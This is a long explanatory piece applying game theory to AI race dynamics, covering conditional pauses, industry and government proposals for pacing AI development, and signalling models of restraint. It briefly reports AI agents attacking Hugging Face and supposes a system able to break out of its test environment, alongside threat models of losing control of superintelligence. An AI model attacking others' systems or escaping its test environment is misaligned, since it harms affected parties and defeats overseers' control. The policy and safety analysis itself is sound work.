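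Employees of the leading companies have asked for the means to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,386 signatories, warns that AI progress may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Industry, governments and society may then need the option to buy time, but every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

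The statement does not commit anyone to a pause, so it does not specify what would trigger one, who would judge whether the conditions were met, or how to respond to rivals that refuse. It concerns the earlier step of developing better tools. These would reduce d, the share of the period for which cheating goes unnoticed, and let companies base a condition on something more definite than rumor. One signatory comments that the effort will work only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

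In September, Amodei took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that two developments had changed his mind since the summer: AI systems were helping to build their successors, which was drastically speeding up progress, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. With today's models, he believes, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies not to halt but to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

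Amodei's plan has three steps. Anthropic has committed to taking the first even if other companies refuse, by giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* adds that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei calls on governments to require other companies to take the same step.

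Evaluators would make Anthropic's side of a future bargain more credible by giving rivals better evidence of whether it had slowed down. Anthropic would not learn what its rivals were doing unless they let evaluators in too. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says the company controls such oversight until the commitments are firm and public.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this may conflict with competition law, so Amodei wants the government's help. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should start work on voluntary standards while legislatures draft laws, because AI is moving too quickly to wait. The companies would write these standards, and evaluators would check compliance. Aidan Gomez, who runs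 the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies from one country would be setting the limits for everyone. A rival might suspect that the limits were meant to protect whoever was ahead.

The third step would bring in China and other authoritarian states. Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A limit on how fast AI systems may improve their successors would be harder, and a full pause would be the hardest. He thinks a country that slows from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and he compares this with treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. A modest limit keeps the gain from cheating (T − R) small, but it may also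 do less for safety, which could shrink the gain from keeping the agreement (R − P).

Two months later, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American law. He proposed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, each significantly more capable model would trigger a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before the company could use it to help build future models. A government agency could extend the wait. The government could also block a release, or even training inside a company, if either posed an unacceptable risk.

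For American companies, a law of this kind would replace the threat to resume. A conditional pause is weak in Chicken because a developer has to start a dangerous race to punish a rival that does not comply. Under the law, the government could impose the penalty instead. It would still have to detect violations, and it would need rules it could apply. Lifland expects decisions to block a model to involve contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is immature, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors may find it easier to count chips or days than to decide whether a model is safe enough.

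Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security work. Neither this nor its six-week delay depends on what rivals do. Tech Trenches observes that the company has dropped the condition about rivals and kept the right to decide when its pause ends. A rival therefore has no reason to follow suit just to keep Anthropic from resuming, though it may have other reasons.

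The effect on the pace of AI may be small. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the postponement. If the 14-day wait applied to every model, fully automated AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

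The longer wait could probably fit within America's lead. In a passage from his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. America could therefore impose the wait on its own companies and stay ahead even if China refused to slow down, provided China did not speed up. Amodei would also restrict China's access to advanced chips and make American models harder to steal or copy, which would help preserve the lead. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, several times longer than that lead, so his plan depends on China accepting the condition, or at least believing that America would resume.

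## Whether AI development has the payoffs of Chicken

Whether a pause by one AI developer encourages its rival to race depends on which game they are in. In Chicken it does, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma the rival would race anyway. The payoffs in the running example are invented, so they cannot show which game is the right model. Several researchers have derived payoffs from assumptions about what a developer could win and how likely a catastrophe is. Most of their models produce a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. Chicken usually arises only if racing is much more dangerous when both developers race than when one does, and some of the models rule this out by assumption.

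### One winner and one source of danger

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, responds to people who say that nobody can stop developing AI because their rivals would carry on. One of these people, Hunter Ash, argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that for people who fear superintelligence, building it is the same act as "firing" it. He concludes that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

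In the post's model, two equal sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing changes and both get 0. If one does, it wins. If both do, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gains as much as the loser loses. But with probability a, the winner loses control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both sides. Only the winner's system matters, because the post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or stop anyone from building another.

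Let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9. The four payoffs are then

T = (1 − a) − 9a = 1 − 10a

R = 0

S = −(1 − a) − 9a = −1 − 8a

P = −9a.

P has only one term, for catastrophe, because each side is as likely to win as to lose and those payoffs cancel out. T is above R when a is below 10 percent, and P is above S unless catastrophe is certain. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma below 10 percent and a Stag Hunt above it. If a catastrophe is d times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + d), which is 1 percent when d is 99. Ash's threshold of 50 percent is right only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

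The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, because T and R are both payoffs against a rival that has already stopped. Fear of losing still makes mutual restraint harder to reach in the Stag Hunt. At a risk of 12 percent, a developer should hold back only if it is more than 81 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing is worth −3 instead of −1, it has to be 90 percent sure.

The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more and that other chief executives call it real, and it concludes that an agreement should be possible given the companies' own beliefs. That depends on what they think they could win. A reader commented under the post that, for someone who expects to shape the whole future, winning might be as good as doom is bad. The reader added that, for an individual, getting superintelligence soon could mean the difference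 between dying of old age and living more or less forever. A leader who thinks like this could have a threshold close to Ash's.

Chicken cannot occur in this model. It requires the payoff from holding back while the rival races (S) to be higher than the payoff when both race (P), but P − S = 1 − a, which is never negative. If the rival is racing, the risk, a, is the same whether or not the developer races too, so holding back only gives up an even chance of winning.

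Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same thing in a model of when to deploy AGI. Each player can go first or let its rival do so. A misaligned system would harm both equally, whoever deploys it, so the harm doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. Suppose that deployment costs 1, the system is safe with probability 80 percent, a catastrophe causes each player a loss of 100, and the loser of the race gets no share of the prize. A player will then go first if the prize is worth more than 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

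Players who think they are safer than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If a player believes its system is 10 percentage points less likely to fail than a rival's, going first is worth an extra 10 to that player in this example. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The same belief supports the argument that careful developers should stay in the race.

Tan's comparison assumes that someone is about to deploy, and that the system will be equally dangerous whether or not the other player gives way. But in Tan's model, systems become safer with more research time. If one player's withdrawal gave the other more time, the expected harm would no longer be the same in both cases, and the comparison would have to include it.

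### When a second racer adds danger

The LessWrong model can produce all four games if the joint-race risk is allowed to exceed the lone-race risk, an extension that is not in the post. Let a now be the lone-race risk and b the joint-race risk. T and S still depend on a, because only one developer is racing, but P becomes −9b.

| Lone-race risk | Joint-race risk | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
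| 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.4 | −0.9 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.4 | −1.8 | Chicken |
| 12% | 20% | −0.2 | 0 | −1.96 | −1.8 | Stag Hunt |
| 12% | 30% | −0.2 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.7 | Harmony |

The lone-race risk determines whether a developer would race past a rival that has stopped. At 5 percent it would, and at 12 percent it would not. The joint-race risk then determines whether it would yield to a rival that is racing. With these payoffs, it should yield if

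b − a > (1 − a)/9,

which means that the second racer has to add about 10 or 11 percentage points of risk.

Chicken therefore requires a lone race to be fairly safe and a joint race to be much less so. Because the lone-race risk, a, has to be below 10 percent and the second racer has to add at least 10 percentage points, the joint-race risk must be more than twice the lone-race risk. This ratio holds however bad the catastrophe is, as long as losing is as bad as winning is good. If the catastrophe is worth −99, smaller risks are enough to produce Chicken, but the lone-race risk must then be below 1 percent.

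*Claim*, an informal forum post whose author admits to not checking the algebra carefully, treats each racer as an independent chance of disaster. If each racer has an 8 percent chance of causing disaster, two have a combined chance of 15.4 percent, slightly less than double. With the payoffs used here, independent risks of this kind never produce Chicken. They do if losing is worth 0 instead of −1 and the risk from a lone racer is between 5.3 and 10 percent.

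The post applies its coin tosses to the "pivotal act", an action by which the first safe superintelligence would stop everyone else from building one. If such an act is possible, the second coin is never tossed, so only the winner's system matters, as in the LessWrong model. A developer facing a racing rival then has no reason to yield, so believing in a pivotal act could encourage developers to race.

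How much a developer fears losing matters more here than in the original model. With a lone-race risk of 5 percent, the joint-race risk above which it should yield to a racing rival is 10 percent if losing is worth 0, 16 percent if losing is worth −1, and 29 percent if losing is worth −3. Two companies that regard each other as ordinary competitors could therefore be in a game of Chicken while two hostile governments facing the same technical dangers were in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

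The game in the table also deters racing much less than the running example does. S − P is only 0.4 and T − R is 0.5, whereas in the running example S − P was seven times T − R. In the mixed equilibrium, each developer races with probability 5/9, and both race 31 percent of the time instead of 1.6 percent. A rival should race if it is more than 44 percent sure that the other developer will stay stopped, so even a pause that the rival doubts can become a concession. The joint-race risk would have to be about 54 percent to restore the seven-to-one ratio. If the risk is lower, rivals have less reason to be cautious than the running example implies.

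In the table's first row, a developer that stops alone lowers its own payoff from −0.9 to −1.4 but cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent.

### Why competition may raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how rivalry alone can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Each team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

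Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, but also makes the AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway. The authors first suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. In equilibrium, the teams then choose a safety level of

μ / (e × n),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, and μ measures how widely their capabilities vary. A large μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. If μ and e are both 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five run an 80 percent risk. Halving the enmity lowers these to 0 and 60 percent. A team with no rivals has no reason to cut safety at all, so in this model the entire risk comes from competition.

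More information can increase the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 0 when nobody knows any team's capability, 56 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when everyone knows every team's capability. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead.

Armstrong and his coauthors do not let teams withdraw. If they did, some versions of the model would become Chicken. Suppose there are two teams, with enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 0.2, so that skill hardly matters. Both choose a safety level of 0.2, accept an 80 percent risk of disaster, and expect a payoff of 0.15. A team that dropped out would leave its rival free to take every precaution and would get 0.5. If the teams valued a joint halt at 0.75, then T = 1, R = 0.75, S = 0.5 and P = 0.15, which is the order of payoffs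 in Chicken. At maximum enmity, a team would get 0 by dropping out, so it would never yield.

This could plausibly make the joint-race risk far higher than the lone-race risk, but Armstrong and colleagues offer no measurements. If most of the danger comes from problems that nobody knows how to solve, one company racing alone may be almost as dangerous as two racing together. The model by Armstrong and colleagues also leaves out any difference in competence between careful and careless developers. If there is such a difference, a second racer could reduce the risk.

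### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

The models so far treat developers as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May, consider two states of which one is ahead. Four variables describe their situation:

- the capability gap, or how far the front state is ahead
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if a safe loser does as well as the winner to 1 if the winner takes everything
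- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes the result of the race depend less on who is ahead or cuts corners.

In this model, each state either races or pauses. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the state wins, and pausing carries none. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one eventually does, so "pause" means something closer to slow, careful development than to giving up the technology.

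The four variables lead to four possible "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, each state does what it expects the other to do, as in a Stag Hunt. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion has different payoffs from Chicken, although it looks exactly like a game of Chicken that the front state has lost. Suppose that the winner takes everything, the loss from a catastrophe is 2, the gap is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.1. The formulas in the paper's appendix then give these payoffs.

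| | T | R | S | P | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front state | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.45 | Harmony |
| Laggard | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.26 | −0.20 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

If both states race or both pause, the front state wins 88 percent of the time. If it pauses while the laggard races, it wins only 62 percent of the time, but those wins are safe. The overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15 percent in a joint race to less than 6 percent. The front state does better by pausing whatever the laggard does.

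The laggard also does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the front state committed itself to racing, the laggard still would not yield, because yielding would lower its payoff from 0.51 to 0.45. A pause by the front state does raise the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, so critics could fairly say that the pause helps the laggard, but not that it caused the laggard to race.

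In this model, neither state ever has Chicken preferences as long as a catastrophe has no benefits. Any catastrophe bad enough to make a state yield when its rival races is also bad enough to stop it from racing when its rival pauses.

A front state in Subversion would do better to change the laggard's incentives than to threaten it. In the example, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.6 would make both states pause, because losing safely would be less bad for the laggard. Doubling the uncertainty would also make both pause, because shortcuts would be less likely to decide the race. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a smaller winner's advantage and greater uncertainty leave more room for a mutual pause.

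The 15 percent figure is the weakest part of the model. It is based mainly on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control at 10 percent or more. Those respondents were estimating the risk of disaster, not how much racing adds to it, and few people would expect a pause to remove the risk entirely. Different figures would move the boundaries between the four worlds, though Subversion could still occur if the front state had enough to lose and the laggard had enough to gain.

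### Would states prefer not to race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the United States and China to superintelligence would be a "trust dilemma", another name for a Stag Hunt. They start from the assumptions of people who, like Aschenbrenner, want America to race for a decisive military advantage, and they assume that states are well informed and care most about survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers, similar to those that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe.

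The first danger is war. A technology that could disable a rival's nuclear weapons threatens that rival's existence, so the rival may attack the project before it succeeds. The rival might not attack if it didn't know about the project or its importance, but large data centers are hard to hide, and there is no reason to hurry against a rival that is unaware. It also might not attack if it thought it could win the race, but if it has a good chance of winning, the race is too close to leave time for safety.

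Even without a war, the winner might lose control of its AI. A system strong enough to defeat every army would also threaten its makers, and it could provide such an advantage only if AI improved extremely quickly, which would give researchers little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the system did remain under control, the few people in charge of it would hold enormous power over their own country, so America might lose the democracy it was trying to protect even if it won the race.

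These dangers make racing alone unattractive, which puts R above T. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want only security and do not seek dominance. In the LessWrong model, that assumption makes winning worth very little. If winning were worth 0.1 instead of 1, with a catastrophe still at −9, the game would become a Stag Hunt at a catastrophe risk of just over 1 percent.

The same assumptions rule out Chicken for another reason. The paper describes an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, outcomes it considers equally bad. It therefore builds. A state that views defeat as no better than extinction has nothing to gain by yielding, even if a joint race is extremely dangerous. But if the American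 government came to put the chance of China building below 10 percent, it should stop. This is why Katzke and Futerman emphasize verification so much.

Their argument is that anyone who believes in a decisive military advantage should also fear a race. It applies less to companies, which cannot bomb each other's data centers and may want to win for the profits. The three dangers must also outweigh whatever a state hopes to gain. A government that accepted the military argument but doubted the others could still have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

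Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a similar result with a formal model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from RAND, an American policy institute. As Tan summarizes it, the game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to one in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan adds that this applies before a race begins. Once both sides are racing, Tan thinks, neither can count on the other to stop. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) agrees that growing existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

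Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that many companies could be racing even if racing is against everyone's interests, because what people do is different from what would benefit them. Chess champions might play chess fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, but that would not make it a chess tournament in the sense that matters. She compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one. The horses may contain treasure or soldiers, and a city cannot learn which by watching other cities pull in theirs.

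Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify endangering others and giving up on coordination. Both arguments hold only if racing is rewarding, or at least if rivals cannot be persuaded to stop. Her point shows that companies' racing is not evidence against AI development being a Stag Hunt or Harmony, though it does not show that it is either one. The companies may have misjudged the risk, or accepted the race as a fact without asking whether they would want to win it.

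### When developers can respond to each other

Each player in a two-by-two game moves once, but in the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and the risk may be greater the further ahead it is.

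Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how dangerous a full-speed race would be, which the authors express as a constant rate of disaster. Two cutoffs divide the possibilities:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race
- between that and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety
- above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

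If α = 2, β = 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The lower cutoff is the growth in profits that both firms give up when they slow down together. Below it, they prefer to race together, as in Deadlock. The higher cutoff is the growth in profits that a firm gives up when it slows down alone. Above it, a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races.

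The middle range resembles a Stag Hunt. Both firms prefer to keep pace with safety, but each should race if the other will always race. Restraint is stable because each firm can see the other speed up and respond at once, as under a conditional pause with a very short deadline.

In the equilibrium where firms keep pace, a leader may slow down or stop while its rival continues at full speed. The rival then catches up, and both proceed at the speed of safety research. At first this looks just like Subversion, so a laggard's racing while the leader pauses is weak evidence that it will keep racing once it has caught up. In one of the paper's examples, slowing down against a rival that turns out never to stop costs the leader only about 1.5 percent of its expected profits, compared with racing from the start.

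Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favor restraint. Hidden progress discourages it, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, restraint can become impossible to sustain if detection takes too long, which gives companies a reason to accept the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes. Above the higher cutoff, restraint survives any delay in detection. Fudenberg and Koh generously assume that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If that research needs access to more capable systems, a pause might slow it too.

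These firms are also certain that their rivals are rational. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper in which a firm that stops cannot restart, drops that assumption. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, the firms race until disaster is certain. When it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to ruin. Faster detection can at first make matters worse, because it lets each firm wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Detection supports restraint again only when it becomes fast enough.

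### More developers, unequal positions and different beliefs

Nearly all these models have two players, while the AI industry has several leading companies. With five equal racers, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it gives up less by leaving. Suppose that winning is still worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9, and that the risk of catastrophe would be 10 percent without the fifth developer. That developer should leave if staying would raise the risk above about 14 percent, an increase of 4 points, compared with 10 or 11 when there are two racers. But with four others still competing, its departure might reduce the risk much less. In the version of Armstrong's model with μ and e both equal to 1, one team's departure lowers the risk from 50 percent to zero when there are two teams, but only from 80 to 75 percent when there are five.

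Two developers in unequal positions can face different games even when they agree about the risks. In the Chicken game from the earlier table, a lone race carries a 5 percent risk and a joint race a 20 percent risk. If the leader would win a joint race 80 percent of the time, its P rises from −1.8 to −1.32, above its S of −1.4, which gives it the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The laggard's P falls to −2.28, so it still has the payoffs of Chicken. The leader will therefore race, and the laggard does better to yield.

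This is the reverse of Subversion, because the two models treat holding back differently. In Roussel's model, a leader can pause and still have a good chance of winning. In the extended LessWrong model, a developer that holds back gives up the prize, and the leader has more to give up. Whether a leader or a laggard is more likely to stop may therefore depend on whether it can stop without losing its place. People who are losing may not calculate this way at all. In a laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind led players to take more risks.

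Developers also act on the risks they perceive rather than the actual ones. Suppose one company puts the lone-race risk at 1 percent and the joint-race risk at 2 percent, while its rival puts them at 12 and 30 percent. The first has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and races, while the second has Harmony payoffs and holds back. Roussel and colleagues see signs that governments and the public have begun to take the danger more seriously, such as the signing of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI by 28 countries. If so, the first company may eventually agree with the second. Until then, an outsider would see one company stop while the other kept racing, and could easily conclude that the second company's restraint had encouraged the first to race.

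## What a rival infers from a pause

In the games so far, a rival that sees a developer stop learns only that the developer has stopped. A real rival would also ask why. The developer may have examined the technology more closely than the rival has, or it may know that it can no longer win. The rival's guess about the reason affects what it expects to happen if it keeps racing alone, and therefore whether it treats the pause as a concession or a warning.

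### Four explanations for one pause

A developer that pauses may have decided to yield, fallen behind, seen something alarming, or decided to stay paused only if others pause too. The table shows how each explanation would affect a rival with Chicken payoffs.

| The rival's explanation | What changes for the rival | Its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has yielded | It no longer fears a joint race | Race |
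| The developer has fallen behind | It no longer fears a joint race, and would probably have won one | Race, though with less need to hurry |
| The developer has seen something alarming | It thinks racing alone is more dangerous, so T falls | Hold back, if T falls below R |
| The developer will resume unless others stop | It expects a joint race (P) after the deadline | Hold back, if it believes the deadline |

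A developer that pauses cannot convince rivals of its reason just by announcing it. A company that has fallen behind would rather be admired for its caution than seen as losing, and it would like the leader to stop. It also gives up little by pausing, so rivals have good reason to doubt its warnings. That doubt is harder to justify when the leader pauses, because the leader gives up a race it might have won.

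### How much a pause can alarm a rival

Suppose, as in the last section, that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9, so that racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the lone-race risk passes 10 percent. The rival does not know the true risk. It thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, with a lone-race risk of 22 percent, and an 85 percent chance that it is fairly safe, with a risk of 2 percent. The average risk is 5 percent, so the rival would race past a stopped developer.

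Now the developer pauses. The rival believes the developer knows which case is true and would pause with probability 80 percent in the dangerous case and 20 percent in the safe one. Out of 1,000 such situations, 150 are dangerous, and the developer pauses in 120 of them. The other 850 are safe, and it pauses in 170. So 120 of the 290 pauses, or 41 percent, occur in the dangerous case. The average lone-race risk after a pause is therefore 2 + (0.41 × 20), or about 10.3 percent. The rival no longer expects to gain from racing alone, so it holds back.

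A pause is weaker evidence of danger if developers often pause for other reasons, such as a chip shortage or a wish to please regulators. If they pause half the time in the safe case, there are 425 of these pauses for every 120 in the dangerous case. The average risk then reaches only 6.4 percent, and the rival keeps racing. With these figures, a pause stops the rival only if it is at least about 3.8 times as likely in the dangerous case as in the safe one.

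A rival can also learn from a developer that does not pause. In the first version of the example, the average risk then falls to 2.8 percent. A developer known for stopping at signs of danger may therefore encourage its rivals whenever it continues, and if it has overlooked a danger, they may overlook it too.

The same pause will not persuade every rival. A skeptical rival that put the chance of the dangerous case at 2 percent instead of 15 would raise its estimate of the lone-race risk only from 2.4 to 3.5 percent. A rival may also trust its own tests more than the pause. If those tests come back clean, and a clean result is half as likely in the dangerous case as in the safe one, the 10.3 percent estimate in the example falls to 7.2 percent. The rival may also decide that the developer paused because of a flaw that other systems don't share.

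Publishing the evidence can help. Suppose pauses are common in the safe case, so that the average after a pause is only 6.4 percent, but the developer also releases test results that are three times as likely in the dangerous case. The average then rises to 11.2 percent, which is enough to stop the rival. However, alarming results are often also evidence that a system is powerful. A rival that learns a system can break out of its test environment might conclude that winning is worth 2 instead of 1, and it would then race alone at any risk below 18 percent.

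Two weak reasons for caution can add up. Suppose the rival thinks the lone-race risk is 6.4 percent, which makes racing alone worth 0.36, and the joint-race risk is 20 percent, which makes a joint race worth −1.8. The rival should then hold back if it sees more than a 17 percent chance that the developer will resume. When it thought the lone-race risk was 5 percent, that threshold was 22 percent. The developer may therefore not have to prove either that the danger is real or that it would resume.

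### When restraint reassures

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how a state that arms itself only for protection can make its neighbors less safe, so that they arm too. The problem is worst when defensive and offensive preparations look alike, because a peaceful state then cannot show that it is peaceful. AI developers face a similar problem. Safety researchers need advanced models and large numbers of chips, so a developer that has stopped racing to work on safety may look from outside much like one that is still racing.

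Jervis's earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), contrasts two models of an adversary. In the "deterrence model", the adversary is an aggressor looking for weakness, so a concession encourages further demands. In the "spiral model", the adversary is mainly afraid, so threats make it more hostile and concessions may calm it. Jervis does not think either model is right in general, because the correct policy depends on what the adversary wants.

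A developer can reassure a rival only if the rival values mutual restraint (R) more than racing ahead while the developer pauses (T). Such a rival would rather hold back if it could do so safely. With any other rival, the developer has to change the payoffs, the rival's view of the danger, or the rival's expectation that the developer will stay stopped.

Even a frightened rival needs some reason to believe that a pause is real. Jervis distinguishes between signals, which a deceiver can send as easily as an honest actor, and indices, which are hard to fake because they are tied to what the actor can or will do. A press release about caution is a signal, while a large data center that stands idle for months is much closer to an index, if outsiders can check that the developer has not moved the work elsewhere.

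James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that they would suffer for breaking. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

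Fearon's distinction between sinking costs and tying hands was about resolve, but it is also useful for restraint. A developer that cancels a training run and loses the money gives its rivals evidence that it had a serious reason to stop, but it can still start another run. A developer that agrees to pay an enormous penalty if it resumes gives them evidence that it will stay stopped. A nervous rival in a Stag Hunt needs that assurance, but a rival in Chicken can take it as permission to race. If a developer suspects that its rival has Chicken payoffs, it should therefore prefer sinking costs to tying its hands, provided the costs do not leave it too weak to resume.

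A reassuring gesture has to involve a sacrifice of the right size. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd considers states that would cooperate with a trustworthy partner but fear the other side only wants to exploit them. A state can reassure the other by giving up so much that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to do the same.

In a simplified example with invented payoffs, two developers play two rounds, the first of which carries a share k of the stakes. Each sees a 40 percent chance that the other is trustworthy, with Stag Hunt payoffs (T = 1, R = 2, S = 0, P = 1), and a 60 percent chance that it is greedy, with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs (the same, except that T = 3). If trustworthy developers hold back in the first round and greedy ones race, each developer knows in the second round which type the other is, so two trustworthy developers can both hold back.

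A greedy developer might fake trustworthiness by holding back in the first round and then racing past a trusting rival. With a gesture of size k, the greedy developer expects 1.8 − k from this trick and 1 + 0.8k from racing at once, so the trick is not worth trying if k is above 44 percent. A trustworthy developer expects 1.4 − 0.6k from holding back and 1 from racing, so it holds back only if k is below 67 percent. A gesture below 44 percent proves little because a greedy developer would make it too, and one above 67 percent is too dangerous for anyone to make. If the chance of meeting a trustworthy rival is below 25 percent, no single gesture of any size will work.

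By Kydd's standard, a brief pause is weak evidence of good intentions because a rival could dismiss it as a trick. Kydd applies his theory to the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union made concessions that were hard to dismiss that way. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same.

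In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed starting with small steps. Under his plan, one side announces a conciliatory step, invites the other to respond in kind, and carries out the step on schedule without waiting for a promise. The other side must be able to verify the step. If it reciprocates, larger steps follow, but no step may destroy the first side's ability to retaliate. This rule keeps the plan from becoming a concession in the sense used here, because a rival that exploits the early steps still has to fear that both sides will race.

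The usual example is President Kennedy's speech of June 1963, in which he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. It is hard to say how much the unilateral step contributed, because the speech also announced new talks on a treaty, the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both sides, and the United States had finished a large series of tests the year before.

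Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, so Osgood's small steps can work even if Kydd is right that gestures requiring little sacrifice prove little. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer is trustworthy, and each step is 1.5 times as likely to come from a trustworthy developer as from a greedy one. One step raises the chance to 27 percent, and four raise it to 56 percent. In the running Stag Hunt example, 56 percent would be enough to make the rival hold back. The calculation assumes that each step is independent evidence, though. A greedy developer that has decided to deceive its rival may take all four small steps, so at least one step should require a large sacrifice.

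A pause is most likely to reassure a rival when a leader in the race makes a real sacrifice to pause, lets others verify it, publishes its reasons and keeps the ability to resume. A rival can more easily see weakness in an unexplained pause by a company that was already losing. These predictions come from theory, and people do not always respond to restraint as predicted.

### Words and actions in the laboratory

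Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, had groups of 20 people, mostly students, play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, three of the four games in this reference. They played each game for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. In some sessions, players knew nothing about their partners. In others, from the second round on, one player in each pair saw either a message stating the partner's intended move or the partner's actual move against someone else in the previous round. Messages were not binding, so a player could display restraint but not commit to it.

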